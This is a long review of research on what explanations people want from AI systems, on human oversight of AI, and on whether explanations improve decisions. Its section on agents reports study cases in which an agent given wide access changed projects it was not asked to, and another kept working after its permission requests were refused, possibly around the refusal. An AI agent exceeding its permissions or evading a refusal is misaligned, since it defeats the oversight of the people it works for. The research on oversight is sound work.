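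The study is limited by its small sample and its focus on trust instead of accuracy. It is also at risk of bias because two of its four authors were informants in it, and one of these may benefit financially if the software goes on sale. The other two collected and analysed the data, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

### Can both studies be right?

Sporsem and colleagues see a clear tension between their results and the finding of Obaidi and colleagues that interviews are the most efficient method. Differences in what the participants already knew explain much of this tension. The employees used the personnel software at work and had three more minutes with it before the study's questions began. The clinicians had to imagine a kind of software they had never used.

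After seeing two predictions, Hanne said in one sentence what she wanted, so no researcher had to infer it from her behaviour. The important factor in her case was that she had used the system on a real patient and disagreed with it. An interview at that moment might have worked quite well. The three clinicians' case is a better argument for observation, because they might never have been able to describe how they settled their disagreement.

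People can have a lot to say about unfamiliar software. Burgath and colleagues included six use cases for Microsoft Teams, which their participants knew well, and six for Envilio, a program for designing electrical grids that the company had only recently introduced. The participants wrote down 48 needs for Teams and 105 for Envilio, although the Teams tables had slightly more steps.

They may have found this easier than the clinicians did because the tables described every step and the work was familiar. It is also easier to say that a step is unclear than to say what would help you weigh a machine's judgement against your own. But Burgath and colleagues have not yet checked whether the needs people wrote down arise when they use the software.

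The two teams also judged success differently. Obaidi and colleagues gave every distinct need the same weight, whether it concerned a confusing label or a wrong salary. Their 133 needs from the interviews include 16 requests for missing features, which are not really requests for an explanation. The cerebral palsy team wanted one explanation that would persuade clinicians to use its software. At the interviews' rate of 11.5 needs per hour, 73 hours would have produced about 840 needs. A list that long would not have helped a team of five with little money unless it also showed which need to address first.

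Nobody has yet compared interviews and observation on the same AI system. Until somebody does, the bank could reasonably use each where it has worked. Before the software exists, it could ask officers about recent loans they found hard to decide and what they had lacked. Once it has a prototype, officers could judge a file themselves and then see the system's recommendation without an explanation. A researcher could note what they ask when they disagree with it, and show them a list of possible explanations only at the end.

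Even this would miss some needs. In the conversations Sporsem and colleagues describe, no clinician asks how often the model is wrong. Nine out of ten infants in the screening programme do not have cerebral palsy, so even a good model could raise many false alarms. If a model correctly flagged nine of the ten affected infants in every hundred and wrongly flagged nine of the ninety healthy ones, half of its warnings would be false. Hanne would have needed a figure like this to decide how much a 76% risk should worry her, and she could not have got it from the graph or her own experience.

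## What do people ask for when their job is to check the AI?

Hanne and her colleagues examined each infant before seeing the model's prediction. People whose job is to check an AI system usually can't do that, because their employer bought the system so that nobody would have to do the whole task by hand.

Suppose the bank lets its software approve or refuse small loans on its own, and gives one officer two hours to check the day's 400 decisions, or 18 seconds for each. She is responsible for all of them, including those she doesn't open. If 2% are wrong, there are eight errors to find. If she opens 50 decisions at random, she has about a one-in-three chance of finding no errors, and after a few such days she may doubt that checking is worthwhile.

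An officer using the software's advice on a single file wants to know whether that advice is sound, but an overseer first has to choose which files to open. Three reasons printed under every decision could easily take more than 18 seconds to read, and they wouldn't help the overseer see which files are likely to contain the eight errors.

### Four conditions of effective oversight

Laws that require human oversight assume that somebody can do this job well. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that a person's oversight is effective if and only if the person has four things:

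- **Causal power:** she can change what happens, for example by stopping a loan before the bank pays it out.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the system, the situation and her own options to recognise a risk and reduce it.
- **Self-control:** she is in charge of her own actions, which she isn't if she is drunk or too tired to concentrate.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do what the role requires.

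"If and only if" means that an officer who lacks any one of the four is ineffective, however much she has of the others. Sterz and colleagues allow the knowledge and power she needs to vary with the context, so checking small loans may require less of both than checking cancer diagnoses.

Explanations mainly help with epistemic access. They can't give the officer the authority to stop a loan or restore her concentration after 300 files, and long ones may tire her sooner. Her power can also affect how much she feels she knows. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This doesn't show that they knew less, but it does suggest that an overseer who complains of knowing too little may partly be complaining that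 she can't do anything.

### Eighty-two answers in twenty minutes

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas and colleagues gave 12 people a checking task before asking what would have helped. The participants, who had all graded exams before, worked in four groups of three, two of computer scientists and two of psychologists. Each group met for two sessions of two hours.

In the first session, participants received two exercises with 41 answers each, a sample solution, and the points an AI system had awarded. They had 20 minutes to check the points, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university regulations required a person to check the AI's points, and asked them to think about how they would approach the task in future.

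Participants then reflected on what they had done, how it had felt and what support they needed, and arranged their notes in an affinity diagram. This is much like an open card sort in which people write their own cards. In the second session, they worked first alone and then together on ways to meet these needs, and each group built a paper model of its ideal screen.

Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI system's. All four groups later concluded that they could not have checked everything this way. One psychologist said that "you still had to read everything". Participants described feeling frustrated, bored or useless. They also felt responsible for the grades, and one said "we can't say it is the AI" that is responsible.

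The materials encouraged regrading. One participant went back to old habits because the answers were laid out as for ordinary grading. The printouts also contained nothing about how reliable the system was or why it had awarded the points, so participants could find a wrong grade only by working out the correct grade themselves. Another participant said this lack of information made it hard to concentrate on oversight.

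After thinking it over, the groups preferred to check a selection of answers. They suggested checking those with no points, full points or unusual content, where they expected the system to do worst. Some wanted to look for students who had failed because the system was too strict, and some chose answers that were easy or fun to check.

These choices affect which errors an overseer finds. One computer scientist checked answers that had received full points because it seemed efficient, but felt bad because every correction took points away from a student. Another looked for students who had been failed unfairly, and enjoyed the task more. A screen built around this second task would help students who deserved to pass, but it would rarely reveal those who passed only because the system gave them too many points. In a medical exam, wrongly passing a student could be the more dangerous error.

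### What the graders asked for

Faas and colleagues grouped the requests into four requirements: a clear understanding of the role, an understanding of the AI system, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other people and the AI system.

To make the **role** clear, two groups left out the usual choice to accept or reject each answer and included only a button to finish the whole task. An "accept" button beside every answer suggests that the overseer should judge every answer, which had led participants to regrade everything. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. Some participants also removed the option to change a grade directly, so an overseer could only ask the AI system to evaluate an answer again.

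This request is unusual because these overseers chose to give up some causal power to use their time better. But if the system repeats its mistake, the overseer needs another way to correct the grade. And without a decision on each answer, the university may be unable to tell a student who appeals whether anybody looked at their answer.

To understand the AI system, participants wanted to know its strengths and weaknesses. All four groups mentioned certainty or confidence scores, and one psychologist would have started with the least certain grades, "where they need me most". Three groups wanted the screen to highlight the parts of an answer that had decided the grade. One group wanted to see the system's general grading policy, which would let an overseer catch a mistake in the policy once instead of in 41 separate answers.

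Faas and colleagues suggest that an average certainty for each type of exercise might be more useful than a score for every answer. If the average is 95% for one exercise and 70% for the other, the overseer knows to begin with the second. But this only works if the system is less certain when it is wrong. If it misunderstood the first exercise and confidently gave the same wrong mark to every good answer, those errors would come last in her queue, and she might never reach them.

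Participants' ideas about **meaningful work** included a separate area for students just below the pass mark, encouraging comments for students, and progress bars. Two groups tied the progress bars to small sub-goals, and a third drew one but then removed it. A bar that counts checked answers would again suggest that the overseer should check them all.

For **contact with others**, one group invented a "Board of Shame" where tutors could share funny or creative answers. Another added a chatbot with a human-like name and appearance. A third added a penguin that dances when a student gives a good answer, which reveals the system's assessment before the overseer has read the answer. Some participants wanted to discuss grades with the AI system as a colleague and share responsibility with it. Faas and colleagues warn that this could lead to bias, overreliance or emotional attachment.

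### From the workshops to twelve design considerations

The requests reminded the researchers of SMART, a model from organisational psychology that describes five characteristics of good work: stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable. They compared each characteristic with what participants had said and drawn, then listed considerations for designers. For example, mastery in SMART includes workers knowing what their tasks are. Participants hadn't known whether to grade or to oversee, so the researchers listed understanding the oversight role as a consideration.

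| Characteristic | Design considerations | Examples for the grading screen |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; meaningfulness of oversight | A varied set of answers to check; a separate area for borderline cases |
| Mastery | Understanding of the AI system; understanding of the role; feedback | Average certainty per exercise type; no "accept" button; statistics that show the effect of a correction |
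| Autonomous | Choice of timing; choice of method | Saving an answer for later; sorting and grouping options |
| Relational | Relationship to peers, to affected people and to the AI system | Sharing interesting answers; comments for students; a human-like AI system to talk to |
| Tolerable | Role overload; role conflict | Figures that help the overseer divide her time; corrections only through re-evaluation |

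Only one of the twelve considerations, understanding of the AI system, is mainly about information on how the system works. It doesn't specify which information would help, but leaves that for designers to consider. Faas and colleagues avoided fixed rules because the considerations can conflict. For instance, telling an overseer how many answers she hasn't checked gives her feedback, but it may overwhelm her or send her back to regrading.

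The rest of the table is largely about keeping overseers motivated and attentive, which relates to the conditions of fitting intentions and self-control. This is a useful contribution, because studies of explanations rarely ask whether people could tolerate reading them all day. But the fit with SMART is weaker support for the considerations than it might seem, because two of the three people who analysed the recordings were work psychologists and the analysis openly drew on theory. Six of the participants were also psychologists, checking an exam in work and organisational psychology, the field that SMART comes from. The choice of timing is based more on the model than on the workshops, because participants rarely designed for it.

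The participants were between 20 and 32 years old and had almost no experience of AI support for grading. In twenty minutes they could discover that regrading is futile, but they couldn't learn which errors a system tends to make or how boredom would affect them after a month. In the computer science groups, the same AI model had written the student answers and graded them, so its mistakes may have differed from those it would make with real students. Above all, nobody tested whether any of the designs would help overseers catch more errors. Removing the "accept" button, for example, might focus their attention or let them finish without checking much.

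### When the AI system acts

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Suppose the bank has an agent that completes loan files. It might search the applicant's emails, request a missing bank statement and change the applicant's address in the bank's records. The officer can see all of a loan recommendation on the screen, and it has no effect until somebody acts on it. But by the time the agent reports that the file is complete, it has already changed the address, and the officer may not know.

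*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) uses the term "limited visibility" for situations where users can't tell what an agent is doing, has done or will do next. An overseer has to know these things before she can sensibly ask why the agent acts as it does.

Most of the evidence on what people want to know about agents comes from software developers, who use them to write and change programs. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes. The developers then drew a diagram of how they supervised the work. Drawing it straight after the work probably helped them remember steps they would have left out of an interview.

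The resulting framework has seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing things by hand, and updating reusable instructions. The researchers had first shown participants an older framework for supervising machines such as aircraft autopilots. Its five stages include planning, teaching and monitoring, so the materials may have shaped the answers, as in other co-design sessions. But waiting and manual fixes were not in the older framework, which is some evidence that participants felt free to depart from it.

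### Plans

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers set limits before a task, drafted plans with the agent, sometimes watched it work, and reviewed the result. Plans mattered to them because a problem can have many solutions, and an agent left alone might choose a different one a few hours later.

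Many of them also treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. One said he looked at the plan and the final result and didn't care about anything in between. This saves a lot of reading, but a plan is written before the work, and other developers in the study complained of agents that went off on tangents. An overseer who relies on the plan therefore needs to know where the agent departed from it.

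*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers conducted in August and September 2026. Of those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had requested, 59% wanted it to check in when it departed from the original plan, compared with 34% of the other developers.

Designers may underestimate how much of an agent's plan users want to see. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), people who were building prototypes of agents thought that end users might prefer to see only the names of actions, with no plans. They themselves wanted a fuller picture of how the agent would approach the task. They may be right about end users, but they were guessing about other people, much like the IBM designers who ranked performance at the bottom.

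### Permissions

An agent asks its user for permission before some actions, such as deleting a file. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests and then surveyed 115 others. The practitioners' decisions depended on how much the agent could access, whether the action suited the task, and whether they could undo it. Of the survey respondents who answered the permission questions, 98% were comfortable with read-only access, but 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data.

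A request that contains only a command leaves much of this out, so the person has to work out what the command will change and whether there is a backup. Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests state whether the user can reverse the action, and how.

Permission can also allow more than the user intended. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking but kept working. He couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his refusal. An explanation of the refused action wouldn't have helped, because he needed to know what the agent was doing instead.

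Even a well-designed request may get little attention. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and grow used to the requests.

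Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve actions without scrutiny in four of the seven categories, including destructive commands and access to passwords. The survey can't show whether inspecting diffs makes people more careful or whether careful people are more likely to inspect them. Wu and colleagues propose testing whether a preview of an action's effects leads to better decisions.

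### Records of what the agent did

Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 58% wanted lasting information or logs of the agent's activity, 56% wanted finer control over what it could use, and 46% wanted to see what it had accessed. One interviewee imagined a map of his file system showing "where it went, where it passed through, what it saw".

Respondents chose these wishes from a list, which invites the same "why-not mentality" as a card marked "tutorials". But about half of them left each option unticked, so they weren't agreeing to everything. People might not read the logs closely, since 42% in the same survey sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. In Wu and colleagues' sample, only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did.

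These figures don't necessarily conflict, because a person may want a complete record when something goes wrong and a short summary the rest of the time. For routine checks, Salerno and colleagues suggest putting important actions, unexpected behaviour and accessed resources where people will see them. Somebody still has to decide which actions are important, and a long, complete log is better than a summary that leaves out the changed address.

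Records become harder to follow when several agents work at once. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said he couldn't see what his agent's sub-agents were doing or which instructions they had. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) asked people who build multi-agent systems what users need, and they suggested diagrams showing each agent's role, how information flows between agents, and the decisions made along the way. The builders also thought users often didn't know what a system couldn't do.

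### Uncertainty

One number, such as a 76% risk, can express the uncertainty of a single prediction. An agent's uncertainty can arise at any step, and is often about what its user wants. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common reason developers gave for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%). A confidence score wouldn't have helped much, because it can be high even when the agent is doing the wrong task. Many developers (57%) wanted the agent to stop and ask when instructions were ambiguous.

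People overseeing an AI agent don't want it to ask all the time. In *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at important milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. An agent that asks only when unsure must recognise when it is unsure. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that his agent was wrong about its own reasons perhaps 10% of the time and sounded very confident anyway. Overseers can't use an agent's stated reasoning to decide where to look if they can't tell a guess from a well-founded step. Whether that reasoning is faithful is a separate problem.

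### Asking what would let people hand over more

The wording of the question clearly affected these requests. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and later asked which one thing they would fix or add. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: reliable (the agent gets the work right), observable (it shows what it does and why), bounded (it stays within limits) and reversible (people can limit or undo its mistakes). The table covers the 90 developers who answered both questions.

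| Category | What would make them grant more autonomy | The one thing they would fix or add |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 64% | 61% |
| Bounded | 32% | 12% |
| Observable | 28% | 14% |
| Reversible | 13% | 9% |

People who were asked how to improve an agent mostly wanted it to do better work. When asked about handing over control, they mentioned limits and visibility at least twice as often. The second question allowed only one answer, which accounts for some of the difference. Still, a bank that asks its officers how to improve an agent will probably hear less about oversight than one that asks what they would need before letting the agent work alone.

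Much of what these developers want is control, such as limits on what the AI can do and ways to undo its mistakes. These can prevent harm that no explanation would, and good enough limits leave a person with less to check. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared 21 research papers and open-source systems with five commercial agents. Few of the research systems let users edit or withdraw permissions they had already given, but most of the commercial agents did.

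Developers probably give different answers than the bank's overseer would, because they chose to use an agent, they gain from its speed, and most can read the code it writes. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that approving something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". An officer whose whole job is to approve or refuse might put up with more interruptions, but she would need the agent's actions described in terms of loans and customers, because a list of commands would mean little to her. Studies of developers can't show what that description should contain.

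## Do the explanations people ask for improve their decisions?

Exam graders, doctors and loan officers have said what they would like an AI system to explain. Few of the researchers who collected these requests then tested whether people decide better with the explanations they asked for. Other researchers have tested how explanations affect decisions, but mostly using explanations the researchers had chosen.

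### How to test an explanation

In the basic experiment, researchers give two groups the same cases and recommendations but show only one group the explanation. Some of the recommendations must be wrong. The researchers then count correct decisions, because asking people whether the explanation was useful would only measure satisfaction.

Suppose a bank runs this test on 100 old loan files whose right answers it now knows. The software makes the right recommendation on 80 files and the wrong one on 20. An officer can only approve or refuse a loan, so overruling a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer.

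| Invented results for 100 files | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| Total agreement with the software | 78 | 88 |
| Correct decisions | 70 + 12 = 82 | 76 + 8 = 84 |

With the explanation, the officers make two more correct decisions overall, but they accept 12 of the software's 20 errors instead of 8. If the bank employs them to catch those errors, the explanation has made them worse at their job.

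Whether the trade is worthwhile depends partly on costs. The officers gain six files and lose four, so the explanation does more harm than good if accepting a bad recommendation costs more than 1.5 times as much as overruling a good one. It also depends on how often the software is right. With the explanation, officers accept 7.5 percentage points more of the right recommendations and 20 points more of the wrong ones. These effects cancel out when the software is right about 73% of the time. If a recession changed who repays their loans and the software's accuracy fell to 60%, officers with the same habits would make 73 correct decisions with the explanation and 76 or 77 without it.

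*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes a real experiment in which the same pattern occurred. Radiologists who saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the model, made more accurate diagnoses than radiologists who saw no explanation, but they overruled the model's wrong outputs less often.

An experiment with no wrong recommendations would not detect this. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers included only cases where the advice was correct. Panigutti and colleagues' test of the heart-attack software also included no wrong advice.

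Researchers also need to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does this by revealing the two in stages. A review of medical imaging studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, includes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. A comparison of only the first and last figures would attribute all six points of improvement to the explanation, although 5.2 of them came with the prediction alone.

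Another check is to swap in a false explanation. If it persuades people as well as a genuine one, they aren't using its content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the reasons for the recommended dose in ten cases, so that each input appeared with another input's contribution, without telling the clinicians.

### Preferring one explanation and deciding better with another

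Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared what people preferred with how well they decided. Participants saw 24 pictures of meals, and the question for each was whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI system gave recommendations, six of which were wrong.

The system gave two types of explanation. One showed four meals it had classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. Each participant who received explanations saw both.

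In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the system's answer. Researchers call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decision people would use the system to make. In the second experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 had recommendations with explanations, 19 had recommendations alone, and 18 had no help.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
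| Preferred by people predicting the system's answer | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people judging the meals | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgements when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who judged the meals preferred the list of ingredients to the pictures of similar meals, trusted it more and found it more helpful. But they caught more of the system's errors when they saw the similar meals. In one case the system had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and four pictures of fries beside the churros made the mistake easy to see.

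Explanations of either kind did raise overall accuracy, from 68% to 74%. The evidence for this increase is weaker than it appears from the published significance test. The test has 2,014 degrees of freedom, as it would if the researchers had treated all 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. Answers from one person tend to resemble each other, and the group without explanations had only 19 people. The comparison between the two types of explanation is more reliable, because each of the 65 people who received explanations saw both types and the test accounted for this. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and report the same main results.

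The reversal of preferences is a problem for elicitation because someone who sorts cards or comments on a mock-up concentrates on the explanation, much like a person doing the proxy task. At work, the same person would concentrate on the loan or the patient. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 more people to judge the meals while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Talking may have made them attend more closely to the explanations, but most were graduate students, which could also explain their preference. If talking does have this effect, a think-aloud card sort may record preferences that disappear at work.

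People also judge their own performance poorly. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants who felt more confident tended to do worse. In another, participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanations hid the bias as when they revealed it.

### Better explanations and the same accuracy

Before 2020, several experiments found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in nearly all of these, the AI system would have done better without the person. In one, people alone identified fake reviews 51% of the time, the AI system 87%, and the two together 75%. When the system is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will improve their results, even an explanation with no useful content.

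Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI system did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Everyone who received a recommendation also saw how confident the system was, so the study tested whether explanations helped beyond that confidence figure.

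None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy on any of the three tasks compared with showing only the system's recommendation and confidence. For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. People reached 89% when they saw the system's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the influential words were highlighted as well. For beer reviews and the law test, explaining the recommended answer led to better decisions when the system was right and worse ones when it was wrong, as in the loan example. For book reviews, however, the explanation made accuracy about 5% better when the system was wrong. Most people could spot those errors unaided, which may have taught them to be wary.

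Part of this study comes close to testing an explanation that users asked for. In a pilot, participants said they wanted better explanations because the highlighted words sometimes made no sense. Bansal and colleagues responded by adding explanations that a person had written or selected. When the system was unsure, these also included reasons for another answer.

A larger share of participants found the AI system's help useful when they saw the handmade explanations than when they saw only its confidence score: 70% versus 57% for the beer reviews, 65% versus 49% for the book reviews, and 63% versus 45% for the law test. But the handmade explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the automatic ones for the reviews, or over the confidence score alone for the law test.

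But the participants had asked only for better quality and had no say in the form or content. The "expert" who selected the phrases for the reviews was one of the paper's authors. So the experiment shows that satisfying a complaint about explanations can raise approval without raising accuracy, but it doesn't test a design that users specified in detail.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Explanations could still be worth having if they protected people from a badly flawed model. Regulators had recommended them to reduce the harm from models' errors, but nobody had established that they worked. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

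The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a systematically biased model made them for the other three. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations that marked the parts of the X-ray each prediction was based on.

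| Change from accuracy without AI (73.0%) | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw the explanation did 2.3 points better than those who didn't (the published figure, calculated before rounding). The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanation may have slightly worsened performance or improved it by a fair amount. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have prevented only about two-thirds of the loss caused by the biased model.

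In an interview with The Hospitalist, Sarah Jabbour said the biased model had focused entirely on areas of the X-ray unrelated to the patient's condition. She and her colleagues expected clinicians to notice this in the explanations and stop relying on the model's predictions, which "was surprisingly not the case". The participants were younger than average and completed a web survey. Other specialists might have understood the images better.

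Unlike some of the explanations that Bansal and colleagues tested, these did not increase overreliance, but they did not prevent it either. To benefit, a clinician had to see that the marked area was irrelevant, conclude that the model was unsound, and disregard its prediction. A written warning about the patients for whom the model's predictions tend to be wrong would require less inference. Users often ask for this kind of information, but the experiment did not include it.

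### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent summary is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which combines the results of many experiments with a total of 4,589 participants. On average, people performed better with an AI system and explanations than with no support, but the explanations added little to the benefit of the AI system alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits, so even the small average benefit of explanations may be an overestimate.

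Haag also found no significant difference between types of explanation. Much of the elicitation research is about which type people want, and this result suggests that the choice may often matter less for their decisions than they think. The types could still differ in their effects within a single job, because the experiments involved different tasks and people, which could hide such differences. A small average effect can also hide a pattern like the one in the loan example, where gains on right recommendations offset losses on wrong ones.

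*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), an experiment on explanations written by large language models, did look at the two separately. People relied on the AI system more when it gave explanations, and much of the increase came from cases where it was wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed. People were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw the prediction alone. The most persuasive explanations made them much slower. The researchers describe the breakdown by right and wrong predictions as exploratory, so it needs confirmation, but it closely resembles the earlier findings.

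*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a recent review of research on clinicians, is less discouraging. It found that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in very accurate AI systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, which is what designers hope for. But clinicians' performance fell substantially when the AI system was wrong, and in some studies explanations made them more likely to accept wrong advice.

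*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of people without medical training reading radiology reports, also provides a clear counterexample. When both the reader and the AI system had been wrong, readers moved towards the correct answer after seeing the explanation for the system's incorrect one. The explanation apparently made them reconsider their own answer. This can happen when an explanation gives people something to check for themselves, as the cerebral palsy graph did by directing clinicians to particular seconds of video.

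The newer evidence therefore supports the earlier conclusion that explanations add little to average accuracy. Whether they increase overreliance seems to depend on the task, the explanation and how good the system is.

Many studies still don't measure decisions. The review of medical imaging rated only eight studies, about 16% of the total, as having a low risk of bias. In the one it calls the most rigorous, researchers randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to one of three kinds of explanation, and counterfactuals scored highest on understanding, trust and satisfaction. By those measures, the ingredient list in the meal experiment would also have looked like the better explanation.

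### What clinicians say they want

Two interview studies from 2026 give examples of users' satisfaction with explanations. Haas and colleagues showed a prototype to 15 people who treat heart patients in Germany: 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist. The prototype uses seven blood values to estimate the risk that a patient's heart failure is about to get dangerously worse. Each person saw three explanations of the same prediction.

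One explanation was a SHAP bar chart of how much each blood value had raised or lowered the risk. Another was a table of counterfactuals. The last was an "anchor", a rule that two values alone were enough to put the patient in the high-risk group. Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the chart first. It was quick to read, and ten people said it matched their own clinical reasoning. Eight wanted a combination, such as the chart by default with the counterfactuals one click away.

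The interviews revealed problems that a developer could fix before testing anything. Six people read the rows of the counterfactual table as measurements over time, when each row was a separate what-if version of the same patient's values. One cardiologist noticed a suggested sodium level that would be "incompatible with life", and warned that the table might prompt somebody to give an inappropriate blood transfusion. Participants also asked for trends and for normal ranges beside each value. One said he learned little from a risk of 83%, but would call the patient immediately if he knew it had risen tenfold.

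The interviews can't show whether the chart would help anyone recognise a wrong prediction. SHAP divides up a wrong prediction in the same way as a right one, so a chart that matches a cardiologist's expectations can accompany either. Nine participants nevertheless thought they could learn something from the chart about how accurate the prediction was. Each participant also saw just one patient, and nobody had to make a decision.

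For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses working in intensive care in Australia. Their software warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. For each of two patients, the researchers used two techniques to list the three main factors behind the warning. In the first case, one technique put the vital sign that later set off the alarm at the top of its list, and the other left it out. In the second case, both listed it but ranked it differently.

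The clinicians weren't very concerned about these conflicts as long as the warning was accurate. Most of them thought they should respond to a warning by examining the patient, whatever reasons it listed. That makes sense at a bedside, but a loan officer who has only the file and gets two different sets of reasons for a refusal can't make a similar direct check.

Their condition is also hard to apply, because both warnings in the study were correct and the clinicians could assume so. At work, nobody knows whether a warning is correct when it arrives. Rahman and colleagues recognise this gap and call for research on cases where the software conflicts with the clinician's own reasoning.

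Six of the 14 trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and six wanted to know how certain the system was or whether it might be biased. One doctor asked for "some idea of how confident the system is". *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, similarly argues that clinicians who are satisfied that a system is accurate and reliable do not necessarily need an in-depth explanation of each output.

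Stated preferences are good evidence of what people can read, what they would ignore, what they misunderstand and what they find missing. Developers need this evidence because an explanation that people misread or skip is unlikely to help. But people can't report whether they would have caught an error they never noticed, so their preferences can't show which explanation would lead to better decisions.

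### The experiment that would decide it

To find out whether elicitation improves decisions, researchers would have to compare an explanation that users specified with the one developers would have provided by default. At the bank, one group of officers would design the screen. Other officers would then all review the same files, some with that screen, some with the developers' screen, and some with only the recommendation and its confidence. The files would include the kinds of errors the software makes in practice.

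None of the experiments or co-design projects described above tested whether explanations specified by users lead to better decisions than the developers' default. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues comes closest, but its participants only asked for higher quality. So there is no direct evidence here either way.

### What advocates of elicitation can reply

Advocates can fairly object that users had not asked for most of the explanations that failed. Researchers chose the highlighted words, marked X-rays and lists of ingredients. Ma suggests that XAI has had few successes in real applications because of a gap between what designers intend an explanation to do and how users perceive it. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 heart studies, almost half of which did not evaluate their explanations. Only 11% relied on feedback from health professionals.

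This objection is weaker when users choose among existing techniques. Most of the German clinicians, given a choice, picked a chart of influential inputs, which is similar to the highlighted words that did not improve accuracy in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Offering such a choice could therefore lead to much the same explanations as before. The objection is stronger for requests that go beyond those techniques, such as normal ranges, trends, known weaknesses and the kinds of cases a system gets wrong. The experiments above hardly tested these, so they provide little evidence on whether such information would help.

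Explanations also have purposes other than improving the decision at hand. The German clinicians could imagine using the bar chart to discuss a prognosis with a patient, the counterfactuals to train colleagues, and the short rule in a letter to a family doctor. Several of the Australians' comments were about junior staff, who might learn from explanations that a senior doctor doesn't need. A bank may owe a refused applicant its reasons whether or not they help the officer spot an error.

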